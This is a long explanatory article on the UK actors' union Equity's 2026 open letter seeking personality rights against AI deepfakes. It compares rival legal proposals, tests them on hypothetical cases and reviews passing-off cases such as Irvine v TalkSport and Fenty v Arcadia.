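# The personality rights UK actors demanded against AI deepfakes in November 2026

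## The open letter and the harms it names

A personality right is a person's legal right to control the use of their identity, such as their face and voice. France, Germany and many American states recognise some version of it. The United Kingdom has no general personality right, which for a long time mattered mainly to celebrities whose faces appeared on T-shirts or in advertisements without their agreement. Generative AI has widened the problem because almost anyone can now produce a digital replica, a computer-generated imitation of a real person's face, body, voice or manner that is realistic enough to pass for them. Many replicas are harmless and made with the person's agreement, as when a studio creates a younger version of an actor for a flashback. A deepfake is a digital replica, made with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not, usually without their consent.

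On 30 November 2026, Equity, the British performers' union, publicised an open letter asking the government for personality rights against unauthorised and malicious replicas. The signatories want these rights for everyone, not only performers. They include Kate Winslet, Ian McKellen, Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett, along with several thousand others, most of them unknown to the public.

### The campaign and its signatories

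Equity represents 50,000 actors, dancers, singers, voice artists and other entertainment workers, according to Morning Star's *Equity urges members to vote to protect them from AI abuses*. The union had wanted personality rights for well over a year before the letter. Delegates at its 2025 conference voted to have the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, lobby the government for them, according to Morning Star's *Creatives need a ‘regime of personality rights’ to protect them against AI*. Equity (2026) repeated the demand on 30 September 2026 in reply to a speech by Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Nandy had promised the Labour Party conference that she would tackle abusive and non-consensual images. The open letter went to her two months after Equity's reply.

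The open letter began as *Protect Performers*, a petition on Megaphone UK, a website that trade unions use for campaigns. Ten people had signed by the late afternoon of 19 November, and only 100 had signed two days later. On 23 November the petition passed 500 signatures at 17:22 and 1,000 at 17:36. By the morning of 25 November it had 5,000. The sudden jump looks like the effect of an email to a membership list. The press coverage of 30 November came too late to explain it.

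News reports gave different signature totals. Europa Press' *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet o Ian McKellen reclaman al Gobierno británico* (2026) reported more than 5,000 Equity members, and The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) reported 5,000 members. Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026), published by TheWrap on the evening of 30 November, London time, reported more than 6,000 people. These totals are broadly compatible, because the petition passed 5,000 on 25 November and kept collecting names. "People" is also safer than "members", because the text invites the union's "members and supporters" to sign. Even if all 6,000 signatories belonged to Equity, they would be about one in eight of its members.

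Far fewer of the names are famous, and The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026) lists 25 of them. Eleven hold office in Equity, including its general secretary, Paul W Fleming, its president, Lynda Rooke, and three trustees, Dench, Adrian Lester and Imelda Staunton. The other fourteen are well-known performers listed without a union title, including Winslet, McKellen, Blanchett, Olivia Colman, Brian Cox, Stephen Fry and Emma Thompson.

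Other campaigners made similar demands. Europa Press noted that about 4,000 French artists had signed a public appeal in February on the unauthorised use of their images and voices. Within a week of the British letter, intellectual property expert Hayleigh Bosher launched a separate UK petition for personality rights. Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026) presents her petition as a follow-up to Equity's.

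### From copied works to copied people

The eight-sentence letter opens with a request for personality rights. The signatories then accuse AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works to train their models", in disregard of copyright law. "Theft" is a figure of speech here, since the legal term for copying a protected work without permission is infringement. Personality rights would not settle this second complaint, because copyright covers works, such as a film or a sound recording, while a personality right would cover the person who appears in them. A company could license every film it trained on and still sell a tool that imitates Kate Winslet. A government could therefore resolve either complaint without resolving the other. Equity probably put them together because both concern a lack of consent and often involve the same companies.

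The signatories then describe what they call a new threat: "Lifelike digital replicas can be generated by anyone and made to do anything." This is nearly accurate. Many commercial services refuse some requests, but a determined user can find software that does not.

A voice clone starts with a speech model trained on thousands of hours of recordings of many speakers. The model learns how written words map onto sounds and how one voice differs from another. The software can then reduce a new voice to a list of numbers that reflects its pitch, timbre and accent. The user supplies a sample, sometimes only a few seconds long, and types any text, and the model generates audio of that text in that voice. A longer sample usually gives a closer copy because the user can train the model further on that speaker. Face cloning works in a broadly similar way. An image or video model, trained on a huge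 number of pictures and clips, learns to turn random noise step by step into a plausible scene. A handful of photographs can steer it towards one person's features, and footage of somebody else can supply the head and lip movements. The finished file need not contain any of the original recordings, which matters a good deal in law because several existing rights protect a recording and not the person in it.

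Performers leave behind more of this material than almost anyone. Fleming said in Equity's September statement that their industries are highly visual and that recordings of their work reach wide audiences. The quality of those recordings also makes replication easier. A film actor's face appears in good light, from many angles and in many moods. An audiobook narrator leaves hours of clean speech without music, and the book serves as the transcript. Still, a few holiday photographs or a voice message may now be enough for a passable replica, which is why Fleming added that the risks "are there for anyone".

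### The three harms

The signatories name three harms that they say have already happened, beginning with damage to performers' livelihoods. A performer can lose money when someone uses a replica instead of hiring them, or uses it to sell a product that the performer would have charged to endorse or refused to endorse. The best-known examples are American. In 2023 Tom Hanks warned the public about a dental advertisement that used an AI version of his younger face. The following year, according to The A.V. Club, OpenAI released a voice called Sky that sounded a lot like Scarlett Johansson, who had declined the company's request to voice an assistant, and withdrew it after her lawyers contacted the company. OpenAI maintained that the voice belonged to another actress. If so, any law that gives people a right in their own voice would have to address people who merely sound alike.

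In Britain the evidence on livelihoods comes largely from the performers' side. Fleming threatened in late 2025 to coordinate legal action and mass requests for personal data against companies that used members' voices or likenesses without consent, according to Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent*. In June 2026 the *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* (2026) described take-it-or-leave-it contracts for a long-running children's cartoon that required child voice actors to accept AI use of their voices across the whole franchise. This second complaint doesn't fit neatly with the demand in Equity's letter, because a replica made under such a contract is authorised, at least on paper, and the problem is the actors' weak bargaining power when they sign. These complaints show that performers have reason to worry, but they don't measure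 how much income performers have lost.

The second harm is "abusive sexualised videos of women". Crest Advisory, a consultancy that has studied public attitudes to the subject, says the vast majority of deepfake videos are sexualised and their targets are overwhelmingly women. *New research highlights public attitudes towards non consensual sexual deepfakes*, a summary of the research on a UK police science website, reports that 67% of respondents had seen or might have seen a deepfake. They most often described the content as humorous, scam-related or political, which I don't think contradicts Crest's description. 21% admitted to viewing a sexual deepfake of a stranger, and 14% one of somebody they knew.

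People remember what they see in their own feeds, and sexual deepfakes may circulate mostly where the average respondent never looks. Most respondents (92%) agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, although many thought phone theft was more damaging.

The letter's list of harms ends with deepfakes of politicians "designed to harm our democracy". Opinium polled 2,005 adults for the think tank Demos between 30 April and 6 May 2026, just before local and devolved elections. Thirty per cent, equivalent to around 16.5 million adults, said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Are deepfakes a threat to democracy?* (Black, 2026). The figure relies on people's own judgement of what they saw, and the question covered AI-generated images of every sort, so even an obvious joke would count. Cooke (2026), covering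 the same research for *The Independent*, reported that another 39% were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake. The poll is decent evidence that such material is common and that voters struggle to spot it, but it does not show whether the material changed any votes.

Fraud is missing from the letter, which is a little surprising. Hugh Bonneville, Nicola Coughlan and other actors built their "Save Our Voices Now" campaign around it in August 2026, when 28% of UK adults had reportedly been targets of AI voice scams, according to OECD's *UK Celebrities Launch Campaign Against AI Voice Cloning Amid Rising Scams* (2026). The letter may omit fraud because it is already a serious crime, and catching the fraudster is a bigger problem than any lack of a right to sue.

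### "No protections in place"

The letter's claim that "there are no protections in place" is wrong if taken literally. The government's report on copyright and AI, published in March 2026, confirmed that the UK has no general right in one's own image or personality. But as the law firm CMS summarises it, the report also listed other relevant laws, namely data protection, online safety, criminal offences, defamation, and rights such as trade marks and passing off (the claim against a trader who falsely suggests a connection with someone else's business). Equity itself complains in a note beneath the petition that enforcement of copyright and data protection law is "completely lacking", which implies that there is law to enforce. It would be defensible to say that no single UK law gives a person control over replicas as such, and that existing laws each cover part of the problem.

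UK law comes from statutes that Parliament passes, such as data protection law, and from law that judges develop case by case, such as passing off. Judges in England have so far declined to create a general image right, so Equity is asking for a statute.

The other distinction is between civil claims and crimes. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money or an injunction, a court order to stop. An injunction is often more useful than money to someone whose replica is still spreading. The claimant decides whether to sue, has to find someone to sue, and usually bears the cost and the risk of losing. The police investigate crimes and prosecutors decide whether to bring a case, which spares the victim the expense but also takes away control. The prosecution must also meet a much higher standard of proof. Scots law differs in places. For instance, it has its own defamation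 statute and calls a tort a "delict".

### What the signatories ask for

In one sentence, the signatories demand that every person, "whether performer, politician or member of the public", have rights over their personality, which they take to include voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. People could use these rights to prevent malicious replicas of themselves.

The letter first describes the replicas as "unauthorised and malicious", but its demand uses only "malicious". Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) has "malicious" in the headline and "unauthorised" in the summary beneath it. The difference matters because a right against malicious replicas would require proof of a bad motive, or at least of abuse, and so would not cover a company that clones a voice simply because cloning is cheaper than hiring. A right against unauthorised replicas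 would cover that company, but also affectionate parody unless the statute made an exception. Equity's fuller proposal, which includes licences for performers and a right for everyone to object to unauthorised replicas, suggests that the union means the wider version.

Most of the public seems to agree. Public First, a research company, surveyed 2,060 people in the UK for Equity from 18 to 20 September, and 86% said that anyone reproducing a person's voice or likeness should need permission, according to Век's *Британские актёры требуют защитить голоса и внешность от ИИ* (2026). Equity paid for the poll and released it with the letter, so the result calls for some caution. It is also easy to support a permission rule before anyone mentions satire or news reporting. The government has promised a consultation but not a new right.

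### Four test cases

The three harms are too broad to test a law against, because the result often depends on details such as whether the victim is famous or whether anyone believed the fake. Each of the four hypothetical cases here specifies those details. The first two both concern harm to livelihoods, but the victim is a star in one and an unknown in the other.

Case A is a fake advertisement. A company that sells vitamin pills online runs a video that uses a famous film actor's face and voice to recommend the pills. The actor has never heard of the company. Customers receive the genuine pills they paid for, but many of them buy because they believe the endorsement.

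Case B concerns a voice artist who has narrated audiobooks and training videos for fifteen years, though few listeners would recognise her name. A software company clones her voice from those recordings and sells it under an invented name in a text-to-speech product. Customers neither know nor care whose voice it is. Some of her clients subscribe to the product and stop hiring her.

In Case C, a man takes photographs from the social media account of a former colleague, who is not a public figure, and uses them to make a sexualised video of her. He posts it on a website and sends it to people they both know. He makes no money from it. Some viewers realise that the video is fake, but this does little to lessen her distress.

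Case D is a fabricated speech. Three days before an election, an anonymous account posts a video in which a candidate appears to announce a plan to close the local hospital. She never gave the speech and has no such plan. The video spreads widely before her denial reaches the people who saw it, and a court award a year later would not change the election result.

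## What the proposed right would cover

A statute based on the letter would need to define which features of a person the right protects, who holds it, which acts infringe it and what the holder can do in response. The signatories are clear that everyone should hold the right, but they say little about the other points. Equity provides some of the missing detail in its other statements.

### Voice, likeness, mannerisms and movements

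The letter on Megaphone UK lists voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. Equity's list in September was slightly different, "face, body, voice or likeness", but the difference matters little because a likeness ordinarily includes the face and body. The letter's omission of names matters more, because someone could run a chatbot that sends only typed messages in a real actor's name without copying any of the letter's four features.

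Even a voice, which seems the simplest item on the list, needs a legal test for when it is a replica of another. A court could ask whether listeners would recognise the claimant, or whether the maker used her recordings or set out to imitate her. The two tests can lead to opposite results. Scarlett Johansson would have a good case against OpenAI over its Sky voice under the first test. Under the second, OpenAI would have a defence if the recordings came from another actress, though its earlier approach to Johansson would count against it.

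A test based on recognition alone would let a star stop an unknown actress from selling her own natural voice, which would be an odd outcome for a performers' union to seek. It might also fail the narrator in Case B, because few listeners would recognise her voice. A test based on the voice's origin works better for both women, but the company holds the evidence. Bosher (2026) argues in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?* that a personality right will be effective only if AI companies disclose their training data. Without such a duty, Parliament could tell courts to presume copying where the resemblance is close, and require the company to show where the voice came from.

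Mannerisms and movements are harder to protect than faces and voices, because thousands of people may share a shrug or a way of walking, and performers borrow from one another. But they matter most to performers whose faces the audience never sees. Software trained on recordings of a dancer in a motion-capture suit, for instance, could produce new scenes in which an animated creature moves just as she does. A right in her face and voice would not protect her from this. Guernsey's image rights law already includes mannerisms, as Bosher notes, which suggests that protecting them is workable. Equity has not said whether copying a mannerism alone would infringe the right, or whether the mannerism would only help to show that a replica depicts a particular person. It would be safer to treat mannerisms only as evidence of identity, since nobody could then claim a gesture as their own.

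The signatories want to prevent malicious replicas "being made", so making one would infringe the right. The woman in Case C could then act as soon as she learned of the video, even if the man had not yet shown it to anybody. In its September statement, Equity complained of people who "create and share" replicas.

A right against making or sharing a digital replica would not cover keeping one. A studio that scans an actor with her agreement, and keeps the scan after the agreement ends, has made nothing new and may have shared nothing. A cloned voice raises a similar problem, because it is stored as a list of numbers that produces no sound until somebody types a sentence. Equity, the performers' union, tried but failed to obtain safeguards on "digital replica deletion" in its latest deal with Pact, the producers' trade body, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter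 seeking AI replica rights* (2026). A statute that covered storage would give performers a protection that Equity could not win by bargaining.

### A right to object and a right to license

According to Inquisitr, Equity's policy would give professional performers a property right, which its owner can license or sell and enforce against anyone. Performers could license their likeness for agreed uses and periods. Everyone, performer or not, could object to unauthorised replicas and to false attribution, which presumably means presenting words or a performance as those of someone who never gave them.

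Inquisitr's newsroom produces its stories with AI tools, so its account of the exact terms may not be reliable. The licensing part is consistent with Morning Star's report from Equity's 2025 conference that the union wanted artists to be able to "better protect and license their likeness". But the September statement mentions neither a property right nor any special treatment for performers. Equity appears to want people to control replicas of themselves, but it may not have settled on this structure.

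A property right would give an actor more than a right to object would. She might, for example, let a games company use a replica of her for three years. If she has only a right to object, her agreement amounts to a promise not to object. If a rival copied the replica, only she could sue over her likeness, so the games company would probably pay less for her permission. With a property right, she could grant the company an exclusive licence, and the statute could let it sue in its own name, as UK copyright law does for exclusive licensees. She could also leave the right to her children, and a court could readily base damages on the fee the rival should have paid.

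A right to object still has some commercial value, because anyone who can forbid a use can charge for allowing it. A member of the public could therefore in effect sell permission too. This makes the definition of "professional performers" less important than it looks, but a statute would still need one. The narrator in Case B surely qualifies after fifteen years of audiobooks. It is much less clear whether a footballer qualifies, or a doctor who presents television programmes, although both may earn money from being recognisable.

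Treating the right as property also carries a risk, because a performer could sign it away. A licence permits a use while the performer keeps the right, whereas an assignment transfers the right itself. London Freelance's *So what is a 'personality right' and how could it go wrong?*, an article for freelance journalists, illustrates the danger with a film in which Robin Wright, more or less playing herself, discusses with her agent a proposal to assign her self. Equity's reference to agreed uses and periods suggests it has licences in mind, but people can normally assign what they own unless a statute forbids it.

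The union has good reason to worry about what its members would sign. Equity's *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2023) warned that most performers do not fully understand their rights before signing employment contracts, and that many have to sign non-disclosure agreements without full information about the job. The take-it-or-leave-it contracts for child voice actors suggest that understanding the terms would not always help. A producer who can already require performers to allow AI use of their voices could also require them to assign the new property right.

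Parliament could forbid assignments or limit the length of licences. Unions could also negotiate the terms collectively, which may be the most useful protection, since a performer who refuses alone can lose the job to somebody who accepts. A statement in The Canary, apparently Equity's, supports collective licensing for AI uses through existing union bargaining. The statute could also let a performer's right to object survive the licence, a safeguard that Equity's reported policy seems to lack. Without it, a performer who had licensed "all uses" of her replica could not object if the studio put it in a sex scene.

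### Unauthorised or malicious

A right against unauthorised replicas would cover those made without malice, which the letter's phrases, "unauthorised and malicious" and "malicious", would not. If a small museum cloned a famous actor's voice for its free audio guide without asking him, the replica would be unauthorised. It would not be malicious if the staff chose him because they admired him, the script was accurate and a sign told visitors that the voice was artificial.

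The actor has still lost a possible fee, because museums pay people to record audio guides. A few hundred admirers using his voice respectfully could deprive him of more work than one person trying to harm him.

The opposite case is a replica that is malicious but authorised. An actor might sign a broad licence and later fall out with the producer, who then uses her replica to humiliate her. Because she signed the licence, a right against malicious replicas would help her only if it also covered authorised ones.

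Malice is also difficult to prove. A man who circulates a sexualised video may say that he meant it as a joke, and the court would have to decide whether that was true before the victim could get any remedy. Partly for this reason, Bosher argues that the law should depend on the victim's consent and not the perpetrator's intent. Consent will usually be easier to establish, because the court can check whether a company has a signed agreement, though the parties may still argue over what it covers.

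Equity's other statements point to a consent test. In September the union asked for personality rights to tackle "the unauthorised use" of replicas, and the statement in The Canary sought protection against "unauthorised and unpaid use" of a performer's voice and likeness. Bosher reports that 93% of Equity's members favour new legal protections to stop AI reproducing a performance without consent. The letter probably uses "malicious" because the word sounds stronger in a public appeal. The choice was risky because a minister could legislate only against malicious replicas and leave most of the damage to livelihoods unaddressed.

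### What the proposal leaves open

A consent test covers much innocent behaviour. A granddaughter who animates an old photograph of her grandfather for his birthday without asking him has made an unauthorised replica. The letter contains no exceptions for private uses like hers, or for satire and news reporting. Equity could reasonably reply that an eight-sentence letter is not the place to set out exceptions, but the right's practical scope will depend on them.

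Fault is separate from malice. Someone who shares the fabricated speech in Case D may have no bad motive and believe it is real, yet still make the harm worse. A statute could let the candidate get an order against anybody who shares the video, but restrict damages to people who knew, or should have known, that it was fake. Otherwise, an ordinary voter who was fooled could have to pay damages.

The signatories do not mention death either. According to Bosher, Equity believes that the right should continue after a person dies, though not necessarily for ever. How it would continue may depend on the type of right, since heirs routinely inherit property, whereas a purely personal right to object might end with the person unless the statute provided otherwise. If Parliament adopted Equity's two types of right without addressing death, a film star's family could control her replicas, while the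 family of the woman in Case C could do nothing about the video. Bosher cites the writer Laura Bates on how women in sexual deepfakes realise that such a video might outlive them.

The letter's only reference to remedies is the verb "prevent", which points to injunctions. The narrator in Case B would also want money for the work she has lost, and a licence fee is a sensible way to calculate it. That measure makes no sense for the woman in Case C, who would not have sold permission at any price, so the statute would also have to provide damages for distress. Both might want an order to delete the files.

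The signatories do not say whether AI companies should be liable for replicas that their customers make. The user who requested a replica may be anonymous, unable to pay damages or abroad, while the company that made the software and the platform that carried the result are usually easier to find. There would be many potential defendants, since by 2024 there were 2,298 tools for swapping faces or synchronising lips and 1,018 for generating or cloning voices, according to figures that Bosher cites.

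Bosher would extend liability to tools and platforms. Google objects that this would discourage developers from designing creative tools. Bosher replies that an app for "undressing" people in photographs has no legitimate purpose. Her reply is convincing for those apps, but it doesn't settle whether to extend liability to a general video generator, which may produce thousands of harmless clips for each abusive one. A rule that made the company behind such a generator liable once it knew of a replica and failed to act would be easier to defend.

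### Three other British proposals

Others besides Equity are asking for a new law. In September 2026 the law firm Mills & Reeve launched a campaign called "My Name, My Face" (Business Quarter, *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights*, 2026). Bosher set out a detailed proposal in her March paper and launched a petition in December. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah, in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, describes a bill she planned to bring to the House of Commons on 9 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass, but they can draw attention to an idea.

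| Proposal | What it covers | After death | Toolmakers and platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Voice, appearance, mannerisms and movements | Continues for an unspecified time | Not stated |
| Mills & Reeve | Face, voice and likeness | Undecided | Undecided |
| Bosher | Voice, image, name and likeness | Continues for 70 years | Liable |
| Onwurah | Simulations of a person's appearance or thinking | Possible exemption from the consent rule | Ban aimed at tech companies |

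Mills & Reeve's proposal is close to the part of Equity's policy that would apply to everyone. The firm wants a standalone right for individuals, famous or not, and has no reported plan for a separate property right for performers. Supporters include the footballers Lucy Bronze and Cole Palmer, and the doctor and broadcaster Alex George. George says fabricated content showed him endorsing health products, a situation almost identical to Case A.

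The campaign focuses on impersonation, such as videos and recordings that make someone appear to have said or endorsed something. Case B fits less well, because the software company hides whose voice it is selling. Carol Couse, a partner at the firm, argues that people should not have to depend on several different legal claims. She is right that the present arrangement is hard for a layperson to use, though a law firm may gain from a new kind of claim. Business Quarter notes that the scope and exceptions remain undecided, so the campaign has got no further than Equity on either.

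Bosher's proposal is much more complete. Her right would arise automatically, without registration, and would cover both commercial and non-commercial use. She would add it to the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, with exceptions for purposes such as criticism, review and quotation. The right would always belong to the person, even when an employer pays for the work. This matters to her because some companies now sell "digital twins" of employees, which are models that record how an employee works and makes decisions and can stand in when they are away.

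She differs from Equity most clearly on bargaining power. Her right would be "unwaivable", so a performer could not give it up by contract, even for money. She also suggests a compulsory payment in exchange for any transfer. These two ideas conflict slightly, since a performer who transfers the right gets paid but loses some control. They are compatible if the performer can transfer the power to exploit a replica but keep a claim to payment and a power to object. That would address the worry about actors signing away all their rights better than anything Equity has proposed in public.

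Her case for a 70-year term is weaker. Copyright lasts that long after an author's death, and she reasons that a personality, like an original work, reflects a person's individuality. But people don't choose their faces the way a novelist chooses sentences. A shorter term would protect grieving relatives and give historians and film-makers more freedom.

The scope of the December petition is less clear. Noizii describes it as a call for personality rights and also as a request for a new "publicity right". Lawyers generally use "publicity right" for the commercial form of a personality right, which protects the monetary value of an identity. In that strict sense, the right would help the film star in Case A but do little for the woman in Case C. Bosher's paper expressly covers non-commercial uses, so the petition probably uses the term loosely. In a separate petition, *Strengthen copyright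 laws on our voices*, Peter Caulfield asks for everyone to have "copyright ownership over their own voice". His proposal would not cover faces, and the petition has attracted only a few hundred signatures since July.

Onwurah starts from a different complaint, that tech companies build models of people from their purchases, friendships and viewing habits, then use those models to predict behaviour and target advertising. Her bill would ban creating a digital twin of someone without their explicit consent. Her provisional definition of a twin is a digital representation of an individual "created to simulate human appearance and/or cognitive performance" that also has characteristics such as speech, interactive capabilities, personality or preferences.

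This definition is far wider than Equity's proposal in some respects. A streaming service's model of what a subscriber will want to watch next might count as a twin, although nobody could mistake it for the subscriber. But the definition may be too narrow to cover a fake nude photograph, which simulates a woman's appearance but arguably fails the second half of the definition because it does not speak, interact or have preferences. Onwurah says she means to cover deepfakes and that the wording may change. A small amendment would fix the gap.

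Her consent rule borrows from data protection law, under which consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. That could help performers more than a licensable right would, because an actor who must accept AI use or lose the role can argue that she did not consent freely. But people can withdraw this kind of consent, so a studio would hesitate to build a film around a replica. Children under 13 could not consent, and Onwurah does not say whether a parent could consent for them. If parents could not, producers could not make replicas of voice actors under 13, whatever their contracts said.

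Onwurah also suggests exemptions for educational research and for people who have died, which is nearly the opposite of what Equity wants. If the dead were exempt, a studio that needed an actor's explicit consent during his lifetime might not need anyone's consent after his death.

### The right in the four cases

In Case A, the film star would have a strong claim. He is a professional performer, and the vitamin company used his face and voice without a licence in an advertisement that falsely shows him endorsing its pills. He would not need to show that the pills were bad or that any customer lost money. Damages could be based on the fee for a real endorsement, perhaps with an additional sum if he would have refused the job. If the right covered only malicious replicas, the company could argue that it wanted sales and bore him no malice.

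The narrator in Case B would gain a claim if the source of the voice counted under the statute. False attribution would not help her, because the company sells the voice under an invented name and attributes nothing to her. A malice test would not help either, because the company has no interest in hurting her. She would have to rely on the property right, and her old contracts could defeat that claim. If one of her training-video clients obtained permission to reuse her recordings with AI and passed that permission to the software company, the clone may be authorised. A new right would also be of limited use against clones the company made before the law came into force, unless Parliament covered continuing sales.

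Case C is the easiest to decide on the wording, because the video is unauthorised and a court would probably also find it malicious. The right concerns the use of her likeness, so it would apply even if some viewers realised the video was fake. She could seek an injunction and, if the statute allowed them, damages for distress. But she would have to bring the case herself, probably at considerable cost, against a man who might have no money. An order against him would not remove the copies on other people's phones or oblige the website to delete its own.

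The candidate in Case D could object both to the replica and to the false attribution of the speech. But with three days left, she cannot serve a claim on an anonymous account in time, and she needs the platform to remove the video within hours. Equity has not said that platforms would have to do so. Only the person in the video could enforce the right, not voters. If a candidate's supporters faked a moving speech in her name and it won her votes, she would have little reason to object.

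## Passing off, trade marks and advertising rules

An actor cannot sue in Britain merely because an advertisement uses a replica of him. His lawyers would probably start with passing off, the tort of damaging someone's goodwill by misrepresenting goods or services as connected with them. If he has registered his face as a trade mark, they can rely on that too, and he can complain to the advertising regulator without a lawyer. These routes all depend on someone trying to sell something, so they help the film star in Case A far more than the woman in Case C.

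### Goodwill, misrepresentation and damage

Goodwill is the power of a reputation to attract customers. Suppose a baker has built up loyal customers under the name Harlow's, and a rival starts selling his own loaves as Harlow's bread. To win a claim for passing off, she must prove that customers associate the name with her bread (goodwill), that the rival's use of it deceives them or is likely to (misrepresentation), and that the deception harms her business or probably will (damage). She cannot stop him baking the same kind of loaf, because passing off does not prevent fair competition or even the sale of copied goods, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Fenty & Ors v Arcadia & Anr* (2015).

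This model doesn't suit celebrities well, because a company that uses a star's face rarely pretends that the star made the product. English courts refused several such claims in the 1970s, some of which the High Court listed in *Fenty v Arcadia* (2013). The makers of the television series *Kojak* lost to an unauthorised seller of Kojak lollipops, and a judge refused an injunction against goods carrying photographs of Abba. That changed in 1991, when the owners of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles won because they had evidence that the public expected sellers of such goods to have a licence.

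That decision did not give anybody a right in a character or a face. The outcome still depends on what customers in a particular market believe, and the claimant has to prove this in each case.

### Irvine and the doctored photograph

The leading case on false endorsement concerns a doctored photograph. In 1999 Talk Radio, a station later renamed TalkSport, wanted companies to advertise during its Formula One coverage. It bought an agency photograph of Eddie Irvine, a Ferrari driver then competing for the world championship, holding a mobile phone to his ear. Without Irvine's knowledge, the station replaced the phone with a radio bearing its logo and put the picture on the front of a leaflet, which it sent to 981 potential advertisers.

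TalkSport argued that Irvine could not succeed unless he and the station worked in the same field or he had lost money. The trial judge, Mr Justice Laddie, rejected this. Irvine had to prove that he had a significant reputation or goodwill at the time, and that a "not insignificant" section of the market would take the leaflet to mean that he endorsed the station. Laddie found for him on both points, and the Court of Appeal agreed in *Irvine & Ors v TalkSport Ltd* (2003). It did not matter whether the station meant to mislead anyone, so passing off avoids the problem with the word "malicious" in Equity's letter.

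The station also said that the picture was an obvious fake and that recipients would have seen the joke. Laddie had not noticed the editing himself, and the appeal judges thought neither point affected the message. One witness, an executive at a rival racing team, did think the photograph looked tampered with or posed, but he concluded from this that Irvine must have signed a deal. He rang Irvine's manager to congratulate him and hoped for a free radio.

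His reaction suggests how people may see replicas. Advertisers have long retouched pictures of the stars they hire, and some now generate them with the star's agreement. A viewer who notices that an actor's face is artificial may assume that the actor licensed it.

The parties then disputed the damages. Laddie awarded £2,000, about £2 a leaflet, as his estimate of the fee a willing driver and a willing station would have agreed for such a small campaign. The Court of Appeal held that TalkSport owed the fee it would have had to pay to use Irvine's endorsement lawfully, whether or not it could have afforded it. Irvine's unchallenged evidence was that he would have refused anything below roughly £25,000. His four endorsement deals that year had been worth between about £35,000 and £125,000 each, including free products. The court raised the award to £25,000, more than twice the £11,400 the station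 had spent on the whole mailing.

This measure suits people who already sell endorsements. An actor who has always turned them down would have no past fees to show the court and would need other evidence, such as expert opinion or the fees comparable actors charge.

### Fenty and the Rihanna T-shirt

Between March and August 2012, the fashion chain Topshop sold about 12,000 T-shirts with a large photograph of Rihanna on the front. The photographer owned the copyright and had licensed the picture. Rihanna, whose surname is Fenty, had not agreed to its use.

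In Rihanna's case over a T-shirt, Mr Justice Birss wrote that in England there is "no such thing as a free standing general right" for anyone, famous or not, to control the reproduction of their image. On appeal, Lord Justice Kitchin repeated that English law has no "image right" or "character right" that lets celebrities control the use of their name or image. He relied on an earlier House of Lords decision about the wedding photographs of Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones. Rihanna accepted this. She complained that buyers would think she had approved the T-shirt.

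The judges distinguished buyers who simply want a picture of Rihanna from those who buy the T-shirt because they think she approved it. Only the second group has been deceived. Much merchandise appeals only to the first group. Laddie's example in *Irvine* was a porcelain plate with a picture of the late Princess Diana, which nobody could suppose she had endorsed. Even a buyer who wrongly assumes that the seller has a licence may not care, in which case the false belief does not affect the sale. The Court of Appeal therefore required both a misrepresentation and proof that it was material, meaning that it influenced the decision to buy.

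Rihanna met this test because of facts that few other claimants could match. She had worked with Gucci and Armani, and the High Court found that many young women regarded her as a style icon. Her hair and headscarf in the photograph matched the publicity for her latest album, so fans could think the photograph was an official shot. Topshop had also advertised its links with her. In 2010 it ran a competition to win a shopping appointment with her, and shortly before the T-shirt went on sale it tweeted that she was in its Oxford Street shop.

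There was no evidence that any customer had made the mistake, and the label did not mention her. Lord Justice Underhill agreed that she should win but called the case "close to the borderline". He thought neither the photograph nor the history with Topshop would have been enough alone.

Birss's injunction barred Topshop from selling the T-shirt unless it clearly told buyers that Rihanna had not approved it. A seller who gives that warning can keep using the celebrity's face.

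### Remedies, proof and cost

A successful claimant can obtain an injunction and either damages or a share of what the defendant made from the deception. She can sue before any damage occurs if she can show that it is likely. The money compensates her for harm to her business, but not for distress or humiliation.

Proving passing off can take a lot of work. At a four-day trial, Rihanna relied on five witnesses, including a member of her management team who gave evidence by video from New York, and Topshop relied on seven. The judge excluded statements from three more people Rihanna had wanted to call. He also put no weight on the evidence of a brand-licensing agent, which he found too general, or on a trainee solicitor's impressions of the shop. A two-day appeal followed. The parties were arguing about what shoppers believed, and little of the evidence concerned the face on the T-shirt, which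 nobody disputed was Rihanna's.

TalkSport had to pay £250,000 towards Irvine's legal costs, ten times his damages, according to Osborne Clarke's *Eddie appeals £2000 award for image use*. It also had to pay its own lawyers. A losing claimant would have faced a similar bill for the other side's costs. England now has a cheaper specialist court for smaller intellectual property claims, which limits the costs a loser must pay, but a voice artist on an ordinary income would still take a serious risk by suing.

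### Where passing off fails against a replica

Passing off protects fewer people than the proposed personality right would, because most people have no goodwill. In its March 2026 report, the government accepted that passing off and trade marks might help well-known artists but would not be enough for lesser-known ones or the general public (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). A person can have goodwill without being famous. A plumber known in only one town has goodwill there, and could probably sue a competitor who used a deepfake of him to recommend the competitor's boilers. A schoolteacher shown in the same video could not sue for passing off, because she has no customers and therefore no goodwill.

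An "AI-generated" label shows viewers how a video was made but not whether the person in it agreed, so after *Irvine* the label may not protect the company. A prominent notice that the actor has not approved the product would probably defeat a passing off claim, for the same reason that a notice would have let Topshop keep selling. The actor's face would still have attracted customers, and he would be paid nothing for it.

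Misrepresentation could become easier or harder to prove without any change in the law, because it depends on what viewers assume. If stars routinely license their replicas, viewers will more readily assume that any given one is official. But viewers may stop believing that a celebrity in an advert has agreed to appear if unauthorised fakes flood the internet, and each victim's claim would then weaken as the fakes spread.

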